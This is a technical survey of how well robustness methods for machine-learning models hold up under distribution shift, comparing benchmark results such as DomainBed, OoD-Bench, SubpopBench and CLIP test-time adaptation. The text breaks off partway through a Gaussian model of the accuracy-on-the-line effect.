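# Predicting which robustness method will work under an unseen distribution shift

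## Distribution shifts, robustness methods and the problem of choosing

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and that of the target data, which is the data the model is used on in deployment. For example, a car's vision system may be trained on daylight footage and then used in fog, or a medical scan classifier may be trained on data from one group of hospitals and then used in another group with different equipment. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a model will remain accurate under such shifts, and accuracy often falls.

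Researchers have proposed dozens of robustness methods, which train or adapt a model to stay accurate under distribution shift. The ranking of these methods changes from one shift to the next, but a developer usually has to choose a method before seeing the shift.

### Kinds of shift

Let X be the input, such as an image or a patient's record, and Y the label to predict. P(X) describes how often each input occurs, P(Y) describes how often each label occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of a label given an input. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sort shifts by which of these distributions changes.

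In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Night images differ in brightness and contrast, but a pedestrian in them still has the same label.

In label shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. This is typical when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. In an example from *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025), preventive measures make an infection rarer, but infected people look the same to a clinician as before.

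Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, describe road-surface features that mean "safe" when the road is dry and "unsafe" when it is wet. They use the term only when P(X) stays fixed, but here it is more convenient to apply it to any change in P(Y|X).

A spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in training but may not hold in deployment, fits this scheme less neatly. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) divide the input into core features, which always predict Y, and features tied to an attribute A, which happens to correlate with Y in the training data. They count the breaking of that correlation as a change in P(Y|X). Strictly, only P(Y|A) must change. If a photograph clearly shows a cat, the probability of "cat" given the whole photograph hardly changes with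 the scenery, but a model that relies on the scenery is likely to misclassify it.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) defines all its shifts in terms of attributes. With one label Y and one nuisance attribute A, P(Y) is the sum of P(Y|A)P(A) over the values of A. Spurious correlation changes P(Y|A). P(A) changes when some attribute values are rare in training ("low-data drift") or absent from it ("unseen data shift"). A related distinction is between correlation shift, where familiar features relate to labels in a new way, and diversity shift, where features appear in deployment that were absent from training.

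Real shifts are seldom of a single type. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that assuming pure covariate shift or pure label shift is too narrow for common tasks, and studies a class of shifts that arises when one follows the other. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classifies four of its eight prediction tasks as covariate plus concept shift and the other four as mainly covariate shift. This split is rough, because the only statistic it lists that bears on P(Y|X) is the change in accuracy, which can have other causes. But class frequencies also changed in all eight tasks, so none was a pure example of one type.

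### Cats, dogs and backgrounds

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training images: 450 cats indoors, 50 cats outdoors, 50 dogs indoors and 450 dogs outdoors. A model that labels every indoor image "cat" and every outdoor image "dog" is right on 90% of them. Its accuracy drops to 50% on a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, where it gets every outdoor cat and indoor dog wrong.

Average accuracy on data like the training set hides this failure, so researchers often report worst-group error. A group is a combination of class and attribute, here animal and background, and worst-group error is the highest error rate in any group. For the background-reading model it is 100%. Average error in deployment cannot exceed worst-group error, whatever the mixture of these groups, provided that images within each group look as they did before.

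One remedy is to undersample, keeping 50 images from each group. Background then carries no information about the animal, so the model has to rely on other features. However, this discards 800 of the 1,000 images.

Now take a different set of 1,000 images, with 800 cats and 200 dogs, each half indoors and half outdoors. Here the background is harmless. The trouble is that a model trained on four cats for every dog will lean towards "cat" when an image is ambiguous, which hurts if dogs are common in deployment. Jiang and Teney quantify such imbalances on scales where 0.5 means none, and the two tasks come out differently:

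| Training set | Cats in / out | Dogs in / out | Class and background agree | Share of cats | Share indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked backgrounds | 450 / 50 | 50 / 450 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Too few dogs | 400 / 400 | 100 / 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Undersampling would also work on the second set, but it would discard 600 images, and a small correction to the model's scores can fix the same problem without discarding any. A correction for class frequency does nothing on the first set, because the classes there are already equally frequent.

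Jiang and Teney build 129 such tasks from real photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the best-known similar dataset, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

### How the main methods work

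The baseline is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Its justification assumes that deployment data come from the same distribution. When backgrounds are linked to animals, ERM favors models that use the background, which indicates the right animal nine times in ten and may well be easier to learn than the animal's shape.

**Resampling** changes the mix of examples that the model learns from. Undersampling drops examples from the large classes or groups, and oversampling draws more often from the small ones. Balancing classes requires only class labels, while balancing groups also requires a record of the attribute that defines them. The developer has to know which imbalance matters, and resampling adds no new examples of rare cases such as outdoor cats.

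Undersampling and reweighting are equivalent in theory but not in large networks. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) show why in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, using a synthetic task with one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. ERM uses the spurious feature to classify the majority and then memorizes the minority examples by their noise. Undersampling removes the benefit of using the spurious feature. Reweighting the groups also works, but only if training stops early, before the network memorizes examples. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) had already found that making the network larger lowered worst-group error with undersampling but raised it with reweighting.

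**GroupDRO** keeps all the data but minimizes the largest group loss instead of the average loss that ERM minimizes. It does this by shifting weight during training towards whichever group currently has a high loss. Sagawa and colleagues derive this objective by explicitly assuming that the target distribution is some mixture of the known training groups, which excludes a new background such as underwater.

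GroupDRO's advantage also depends on the network not fitting every training example perfectly, because a perfect fit leaves no worst group to improve on the training data. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with blond men as the rare group, Sagawa and colleagues measured 41.1% worst-group accuracy for both ERM and GroupDRO under standard settings. With a strong penalty on large weights, which stops the network from fitting every example, GroupDRO reached 86.7%, while ERM fell to 37.8%.

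**Logit adjustment** corrects the model's scores for class frequency. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) in training is proportional to P(X|Y) times the training frequency of the class, π. Dividing by π leaves what the model would have learned from balanced classes. This is equivalent to subtracting log π from each class's raw score, or logit, as *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) sets out. In the set with too few dogs, the correction divides the odds of "cat" by four. If the model gives an image a 70% probability of "cat", or odds of 7 to 3, the correction lowers that probability to about 37% and the answer changes to "dog".

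Developers can apply the correction after training or build it into the loss. Both approaches assume label shift, in which P(X|Y) stays the same. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this assumption may fail for very rare classes, because the few training examples may not resemble the test data. Jiang and Teney use a variant that favours small groups instead of small classes, which makes it relevant to backgrounds correlated with the class, unlike the original correction.

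An **invariance penalty** is an extra training term that pushes the model to treat different training environments alike. Wiles and colleagues describe the aim of such methods, including IRM, CORAL and DANN, as an internal representation that is independent of the nuisance attribute. The assumption is that whatever stays constant across the training environments will stay constant in deployment. A representation can contain no trace of the background and still identify every animal correctly only if animal and background are independent in the training data. With linked backgrounds they are not, because 90% of the indoor animals are cats. Enforcing the penalty there without rebalancing first removes some of the information about the animal.

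**Data augmentation** adds variety that the training data lacks. Simple forms crop, rotate or recolour images. Learned forms use a generative model to change one attribute and leave the rest alone, for instance to put an indoor cat on a lawn. Wiles and colleagues observe that success depends on how well the artificial changes approximate the real process that produces the images. For example, random recolouring will not help a model that has learned to recognize sofas instead of cats.

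**Pretraining** starts from a model already trained on a much larger and more varied dataset. Developers expect its representation to cover conditions missing from their own data. Pretraining can help with attribute values that never appeared in the 1,000 images, but it does not by itself stop the model from learning to rely on the background again during the final training step.

**Test-time adaptation** updates the model, or its outputs, during deployment, using unlabelled target data as they arrive. Because the data have no labels, these methods rely on a substitute signal. Some make the model's predictions more confident, some treat its predictions as labels, and others adjust the layers that normalize the statistics of the input. Maharana and colleagues confine their survey to covariate shift and list two recurring failures. Errors in early predictions feed into later updates and compound,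 and long runs of updates can erase what the model originally learned. For example, if the original model relies on backgrounds, it misclassifies an indoor dog with high confidence, and training on that prediction would reinforce the mistake.

### Choosing as a formal problem

The computer scientist John Rice gave the general problem its standard form in the mid-1970s. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, works with four ingredients, which *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2022) restates as a space of problems, a space of measurable features of those problems, a space of algorithms and a space of performance scores. Carried over to distribution shift, let t be a task, meaning a training set together with the target distribution it will face. Let φ(t) be what the developer knows about the task, and e(t, a) the error on target data after using method a. A selector s maps φ(t) to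 a method. Its expected loss relative to oracle selection is

E[ e(t, s(φ(t))) − min over a of e(t, a) ],

where the expectation runs over the tasks that the selector will meet. Oracle selection, always picking the method that turns out best, is unattainable but gives the zero point. If undersampling leaves 20% error on some task and the best available method would have left 17%, choosing undersampling cost three points. Always using the same method is a selector too, one that ignores φ(t).

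Rice's framework gives no advice on which features to measure, and distribution shift makes that gap worse. In the framework's usual applications, the whole problem is available when one chooses an algorithm, but here the target distribution is missing. Validation on held-out training data is a poor substitute. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned each method by average validation accuracy, without using group labels, worst-group accuracy dropped by 10 to 24 points depending on the method.

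Developers differ in how much they can see of the target distribution. With no target data, φ(t) contains only properties of the training set and whatever the developer knows about the field. The table above gives this kind of information. It shows that background and class are correlated in the training set, but not whether they will remain correlated in deployment.

A developer can estimate P(X) from unlabelled target data, and so notice fog or a surge of outdoor scenes, but cannot directly estimate P(Y|X). Even in the simple example, the shift is easy to miss, because a balanced target set has the same shares of indoor scenes and cats as the set with linked backgrounds. Only the pairing of animal and background has changed, and to see that the developer needs something that can already recognize the animals.

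A few labelled target examples allow a direct comparison of methods, but sampling noise makes it imprecise. At 80% accuracy, the standard error with 50 labelled images is nearly six points. If those images are spread evenly over four groups, the standard error for a single group is around eleven points. Methods that differ by three points could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

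A result by Wolpert (1996) might suggest that no selector can work even in principle. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, he proved that for any two learning algorithms there are, loosely speaking, as many possible target functions on which the first does better as on which the second does, when the score is error on inputs outside the training set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with eight kinds of oatmeal bowl, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. After tasting six, a learner must predict whether each of the other two is tasty, which leaves four possibilities. Whatever the learner predicts, it is entirely right in one of the four, half right in two and entirely wrong in one, so every learner has an average error of one half.

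The conclusion depends on averaging over all four possibilities as if they were equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that the six tasted bowls hold no information about the remaining two, in other words that learning is impossible. They see no reason to accept this assumption. Without it, we can conclude only that every algorithm that works from data alone fails in some situation where another algorithm succeeds.

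*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) adds evidence that real datasets compress well. Even networks designed for images find the regularities in tables of airline delays. Labels drawn uniformly at random, by contrast, are almost always incompressible, and no model of bounded size can do appreciably better than chance on a large incompressible dataset. The theorem therefore matters less for ordinary learning, though Goldblum and colleagues distinguish a hard learning problem from a test set that departs from the training distribution.

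Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, showed that, for a fixed test distribution, Wolpert's result requires training and test inputs that never overlap. He thought this setting was of little interest, like training a face recognizer on handwritten characters. But unseen data shift comes close to it. Suppose the developer had 500 images of cats indoors, 500 of dogs outdoors and nothing else. "Judge by the animal" and "judge by the background" would fit the training data equally well but disagree on every image of a cat outdoors or a dog indoors. The developer could not tell from the 1,000 images alone which rule to prefer. Most people would still choose the animal, because they know something about how pet photographs are made.

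The weaker statement also applies to selectors, because a procedure that inspects a training set, picks a method and runs it is itself a learning algorithm. No selector can therefore be right for every conceivable shift. Jiang and Teney accept this and consider only shifts related to those a selector has already encountered, arguing that shifts in real data are not arbitrary. Whether those shifts are regular enough for anyone to choose well is an empirical question.

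## Evidence that the best method changes with the shift

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that test many methods on many datasets under the same rules. In the first large one, the methods performed almost the same.

### A null result in 2020

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied domain generalization, where the training data come from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and the test domain is new. Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures, which made their results hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a shared testbed, DomainBed, and ran ERM and eight other methods on seven image datasets. They hid one domain at a time for testing and trained on the rest. For each method they tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, the values a developer sets before training,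 such as the learning rate. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks.

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned the methods on held-out data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the best method, CORAL, and 65.5% for the worst, GroupDRO. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of their three tuning rules. ERM also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, which they attribute mainly to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning.

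The best method varied by dataset, which the averages don't show. CORAL did best on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but other methods did best on other datasets. The leading methods beat ERM by up to 2.1 points. Some methods trailed ERM by more than that, such as GroupDRO, which scored 7.5 points lower on DomainNet, another collection of images in several styles.

DomainBed also covered a narrow range of shifts. In six of the seven datasets, a new domain changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. The exception is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain.

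### The same images under three shifts

Wiles and colleagues varied the shift while keeping the images the same. For each of six datasets, they chose a label and a nuisance attribute. They created a spurious correlation, a low-data drift and an unseen data shift by changing which combinations of the two went into the training set. The test set contained all combinations equally often. Four datasets show simple shapes, toys or other objects under controlled conditions. The other two are Camelyon17 (tissue images from different hospitals) and iWildCam (wildlife photographs from different camera locations). Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods and trained more than 85,000 models.

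Under spurious correlation, learned augmentation with the generative model CycleGAN did best. Under low-data drift, pretraining on the large photo collection ImageNet did best. Pretraining was also among the best methods under unseen data shift, but its lead came from the four simpler datasets. Augmentation and DANN did best on Camelyon17, and two alternative network architectures did best on iWildCam.

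The results also varied within a single type of shift. Random colour changes hurt accuracy on Camelyon17 but were essential on two of the simpler datasets. On dSprites, a set of coloured shapes, every method named the colours of unseen shapes perfectly, but not every method could perfectly name shapes in unseen colours. Standard augmentation also did poorly when the training set was small. Wiles and colleagues concluded that nobody can choose the best method in advance from the dataset alone, and that it is unclear how to identify the exact shift in a real application.

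Wiles and colleagues also reported clear progress over ERM, which seems to contradict DomainBed. Much of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. Wiles and colleagues counted pretraining and augmentation as methods and compared them with a plain network, whereas DomainBed's ERM already included both for its photographic datasets. The two studies largely agree on the methods they both tested, such as IRM, CORAL and DANN. Wiles and colleagues found that these offered limited gains and were rarely much better than simple augmentation.

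### Diversity shift against correlation shift

In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) offered an explanation for DomainBed's null result. They estimated the diversity shift and correlation shift in various datasets and found that most contain mainly one of the two. They then compared ERM with 15 other methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. The first group includes Office-Home (everyday objects in several styles) and Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from several locations). The second includes NICO (animals and vehicles in varying surroundings).

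Most of the methods not introduced earlier are related to the invariance penalty. VREx, for example, penalizes differences in loss between training environments. Mixup blends training examples, SagNet changes their style, MLDG and ARM simulate the move to a new domain during training, and RSC suppresses the features that a network relies on most.

The table gives accuracy in percent. On each dataset, a method scores +1 if its accuracy is above ERM's error bar, −1 if below, and 0 otherwise. The two score columns give the sums of these values.

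| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Diversity score | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | 82.8 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 94.9 | +2 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 | −1 |
| MMD | 81.7 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.9 | +2 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 | −1 |
| SagNet | 81.6 | 62.7 | 42.3 | 95.0 | +1 | 30.5 | 85.8 | 69.8 | −2 |
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 0 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 0 |
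| IGA | 80.9 | 63.6 | 41.3 | 95.1 | 0 | 29.7 | 86.2 | 71.0 | −1 |
| CORAL | 81.6 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.2 | 0 | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 | −1 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | −1 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 0 |
| VREx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | −1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 95.2 | −1 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | +1 |
| ERDG | 80.5 | 63.0 | 41.3 | 95.5 | −2 | 31.6 | 84.5 | 72.7 | 0 |
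| DANN | 81.1 | 62.9 | 39.5 | 94.9 | −2 | 24.5 | 86.0 | 69.4 | −3 |
| MTL | 81.2 | 62.9 | 38.9 | 95.0 | −2 | 29.3 | 87.0 | 70.6 | 0 |
| Mixup | 79.8 | 63.3 | 39.8 | 94.6 | −2 | 27.6 | 87.5 | 72.5 | −1 |
| ANDMask | 79.5 | 62.0 | 39.8 | 95.3 | −2 | 27.2 | 86.2 | 71.2 | −2 |
| ARM | 81.0 | 63.2 | 39.4 | 93.5 | −3 | 34.6 | 86.6 | 67.3 | 0 |
| MLDG | 73.0 | 52.4 | 27.4 | 91.2 | −4 | 32.7 | 85.4 | 66.6 | −1 |

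No method scores above zero in both columns. RSC, MMD and SagNet beat ERM under diversity shift and lose to it under correlation shift, while VREx and GroupDRO do the reverse. Ye and colleagues infer that most methods can beat ERM on at most one kind of shift, which would explain why they look no better than ERM overall.

The results support a weaker claim. Ten of the 15 methods beat ERM on neither kind of shift. The scoring also magnifies small differences. ERM's error bar on PACS rounds to zero, so SagNet earns a full point there for reaching 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%. MMD scores +2 under diversity shift even though a loss of 4.3 percentage points on Terra Incognita brings its average over those four datasets below ERM's.

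Under correlation shift, seven of the eight wins over ERM are on Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, VREx and GroupDRO have no wins. Ye and colleagues say it is unclear whether any compelling pattern holds across datasets with the same kind of shift.

### When rebalancing helps

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence, from shifts in the proportions of groups. Its benchmark, SubpopBench, covers 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, with more than 10,000 trained models. In the main comparison, the methods had no attribute labels, so those designed to balance groups could balance only classes.

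Some gains in worst-group accuracy over ERM are far too large to be noise. On the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, ERM reached 41.7% and GroupDRO 74.7%, with standard deviations of 3.4 and 0.3 points. On Waterbirds, ERM reached 69.1%, while DFR, which retrains only a network's final layer on balanced data, reached 89.0%. Other datasets showed little or no gain. On MIMIC-CXR, another chest X-ray dataset, the best method beat ERM by 0.1 points. On ImageNetBG, which tests models on new backgrounds, GroupDRO scored 76.4% and ERM 76.8%.

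To find the reason, Yang and colleagues split each network into a feature extractor and a final classifier, then rebalanced the training data for one part at a time. The table shows the resulting change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
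| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

This fits how the methods work. If ERM has already learned the right features but weights them badly, a rebalanced classifier can fix the weights, but it cannot add features for backgrounds that never appeared in training. It is also unsurprising that the classifier gave no gain under attribute imbalance, since a method without attribute labels cannot directly balance attributes.

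The gain under spurious correlation is harder to interpret, because Waterbirds and CelebA also have unbalanced classes. MetaShift is the only dataset that Yang and colleagues list as having a spurious correlation and no other shift, and the best method beat ERM there by 3 points, 85.1% to 82.1%. Much of the gain under spurious correlation may therefore come from correcting class frequencies.

### Do current models behave differently?

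Developers now often start from a large pretrained model, which could make the choice of method unimportant. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, tested this for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with written class names. CLIP can do this without training on the task, which is called zero-shot use. They compared more than 20 ways of adapting CLIP to unlabelled test images. The tests covered natural shifts (new versions of ImageNet, such as sketches), fine-grained tasks (distinctions within a narrow field, such as aircraft models or flower species) and corruptions (including noise and blur). The table gives average accuracy in percent for representative methods.

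| Method | What it adjusts or stores | Natural shifts | Fine-grained tasks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Nothing | 57.20 | 63.76 | 25.51 |
| TPT | Text prompt | 59.91 | 64.99 | 25.55 |
| TPS | Representation of each class | 63.01 | 65.17 | 27.43 |
| TDA | Memory of past test images | 58.50 | 66.49 | 27.86 |
| OnZeta | Running estimate of class frequencies | 59.86 | 69.39 | 29.38 |
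| BATCLIP | Normalization layers for images and text | 57.46 | 64.10 | 30.91 |
| Tent | Normalization layers | 57.55 | 64.29 | 26.94 |
| SAR | Normalization layers, with unreliable images filtered out | 57.47 | 63.93 | 31.62 |
| DeYO | Normalization layers, with a stricter filter | 57.86 | 64.33 | 34.98 |
| Tent with Panda | Normalization layers, with deliberately damaged images as a contrast | 57.77 | 64.49 | 31.78 |

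A different method performs best in each column, and Huang and colleagues explain why. Natural shifts keep the familiar classes but change their appearance, so a small adjustment to each class representation is enough. Fine-grained tasks introduce classes that CLIP recognizes poorly, so collecting evidence across many test images helps. Noise and blur alter the low-level image statistics that normalization layers control.

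They also tested label shift, using streams in which images of the same class arrive close together. Most methods stayed near zero-shot accuracy and got worse as clustering increased. Two methods designed for such streams improved instead. In the most extreme stream, with classes fully separated, MOON reached 71.02% and StatA 53.51%.

A method that helps under one shift can also greatly reduce accuracy under another. R-TPT, a method for resisting adversarial attacks, improved on zero-shot CLIP by 2.4 points under natural shifts, but under corruptions its accuracy was 4.54%, compared with 25.51% with no adaptation.

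*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reversals in models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers nine methods and six datasets, with 7,402 trained networks. MBCD, which balances the influence of the inputs, did best on EPIC-Kitchens, a set of first-person cooking videos, with 64.9% against 59.8% for ERM. On HUST Motor, where the task is to diagnose motor faults at new operating speeds, MBCD came last with 69.1%, behind ERM at 69.9% and the best method, MOOSA, at 78.2%.

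Whether large pretrained models beat trained methods also depended on the dataset. On HAC, which shows people, animals and cartoon characters performing the same actions, zero-shot CLIP reached 91.1% and the best trained method 71.0%. But on EPIC-Kitchens, the best of the five pretrained models that Dong and colleagues tried, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, reached only 39.7%, about 20 points below ERM. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) write in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* that in object detection, too, it is rarely clear why a method works in one setting and fails in another.

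### Tuning without target data

Some of these differences may come from tuning. Developers normally try several hyperparameter settings and keep the one that scores best on validation data resembling the test data. Under an unseen shift they have no such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three substitutes:

- **Training-domain validation** holds back some examples from every training domain. It assumes that the test data will be similar.
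- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** holds back each training domain in turn. It treats the training and test domains as draws from a common pool of domains.
- **Test-domain validation** uses labelled data from the hidden domain. A developer cannot do this before deployment, but it shows what a better tuning rule might achieve.

On Colored MNIST, how IRM compares with ERM depends on the rule used to select models. With training-domain validation, IRM reached 51.8% accuracy and ERM 52.0%. With test-domain validation, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. A model that relies on colour does well on held-out examples from the training domains, so training-domain validation favours settings that fail on the test domain. IRM can find a better model here, but a developer without target data would probably not recognize it.

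This also weakens the comparison between diversity and correlation shift in OoD-Bench. OoD-Bench used training-domain validation for three of its four diversity-shift datasets, but test-domain validation for Colored MNIST and CelebA, which have correlation shift. This was reasonable because high training-domain accuracy can indicate reliance on a spurious correlation. But the tuning rule then changed along with the type of shift, and IRM's 30-point lead over ERM on Colored MNIST was obtained using test-domain data, which someone who has to choose a method in advance doesn't have.

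The tuning rule can matter as much as the method. Yang and colleagues compared several stopping rules that don't use attribute labels. Stopping training at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 15.0 points below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy reduced the average shortfall to 1.8 points. On CheXpert the two shortfalls were 30.9 and 0.4 points, a difference almost as large as the gap between ERM and GroupDRO.

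Test-time adaptation has the same problem. Huang and colleagues found that the choice of learning rate alone changed accuracy by 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 points for TPS. The change for TPS is larger than its 5.8-point advantage over zero-shot CLIP under natural shifts.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete. A benchmark therefore ranks combinations of method and tuning rule, and changing the rule can change the ranking even if the shift stays the same.

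### How much of the disagreement is real

Random variation accounts for many of the smaller differences. On HAC, Dong and colleagues found that the top three methods were within one standard deviation of each other. Two methods stayed in the top two places under all three random seeds and one always came last, but most of the others changed rank from seed to seed.

Picking the highest-scoring method on each dataset also exaggerates the benefit of choosing a method for each dataset. If nine methods were equally good and each measurement had a standard error of 0.5 points, the highest score would still be about 0.7 points above the average. In DomainBed, with training-domain validation, the winners' average lead over ERM is 0.8 points, so noise may account for almost all of it.

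How a method compares with ERM also depends on implementation. On Terra Incognita, MMD beat ERM by 2.1 points in DomainBed but lost to it by 4.3 points in OoD-Bench. OoD-Bench used the same tuning rule but a smaller network, and made other changes to the training setup. When Dong and colleagues replaced their convolutional networks with transformers, MBCD's lead over ERM on EPIC-Kitchens shrank from 5.1 points to 0.7, and MOOSA fell below ERM on both EPIC-Kitchens and HAC.

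The published results can be used to estimate roughly how much choosing a method for each test could help, by comparing three policies: always using the baseline, always using the method with the best overall average, and using the best method on each test (oracle selection). The gap between the second and third is what a perfect selector could add to the best fixed choice. The baseline is zero-shot CLIP in the CLIP study and ERM elsewhere. SubpopBench figures are worst-group accuracy, and the others are ordinary accuracy.

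| Comparison | Baseline | Best single method | Winner on each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed, 7 datasets, training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 67.8 |
| OoD-Bench, 7 datasets | 67.3 | 71.4 (IRM) | 72.5 |
| OoD-Bench without Colored MNIST | 73.6 | 74.1 (RSC) | 74.6 |
| SubpopBench, 12 datasets | 59.9 | 66.2 (DFR) | 68.6 |
| CLIP adaptation, 3 groups of shifts | 48.8 | 52.9 (OnZeta) | 55.8 |
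| MMDG-Bench, 4 tests | 66.1 | 69.9 (MOOSA) | 70.2 |

Within most of these benchmarks, one well-chosen method gets most of the available gain. Choosing the best method for each shift, instead of using the best single method throughout, adds 2.9 points in the CLIP study, 2.4 in SubpopBench and about one point or less elsewhere. Noise inflates all of these figures. However, the best single method is known only in hindsight, and it differs between benchmarks. GroupDRO averaged 1.5 points less than ERM in DomainBed but 4.6 points more in SubpopBench.

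How well a method works does depend on the shift, but this seems to matter mainly when the method's mechanism clearly fits the shift or clearly does not. Balancing classes helps greatly when classes are unbalanced, and adjusting normalization layers helps when images are noisy. These effects are much larger than the differences between random seeds. Most rankings of methods with similar performance are too unreliable to guide a choice.

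Even knowing the broad type of shift would not always identify the best method. Among the natural shifts in the CLIP study, TPS beat OnZeta by ten points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong, but lost to it by two points on sketches.

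## The case for one strong default

One option is to take the strongest broadly pretrained model available, train it on the task in the ordinary way, and use it under any shift, without trying to choose a robustness method. This approach makes sense even if robustness methods sometimes help, as long as the model matters more than the method and a developer who cannot foresee the shift would pick the wrong method often enough to cancel the gains from picking the right one.

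The benchmarks give this view some support. Carefully tuned ERM matched the specialised methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested, and pretraining was among the best options for two of the three shifts that Wiles and colleagues created. A regularity called accuracy on the line also supports this view, because it makes accuracy under some shifts predictable before deployment.

### Accuracy on the line

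In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution (familiar accuracy) and on data from a different distribution (shifted accuracy). For many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line when they plotted one accuracy against the other.

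The line is straightest after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues apply the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. They then fit

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b,

where the slope a and the offset b depend on the pair of datasets but not on the model. The table shows R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

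| Training data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set built the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set built the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
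| iWildCam, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing the hyperparameters, training length or amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which adversarial training, data augmentation and distributionally robust training did not beat ERM on several of these shifts.

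If the shifts a developer expects follow such a line, the developer can choose a method by measuring accuracy on familiar data before deployment, because the model that scores highest there will also do best after the shift. A robustness method is worth using only if it raises accuracy on familiar data or puts the model above the line.

However, the fits cover models from weak to strong, so good models can still differ slightly even when R² is very high. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ERM models stay within about one percentage point of the line on shifts such as the move to ImageNet-V2. Many differences between methods in DomainBed were no larger than that.

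### Why a line appears, and when it should not

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of the effect. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, each with standard deviation σ. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and adds a displacement of size β in a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

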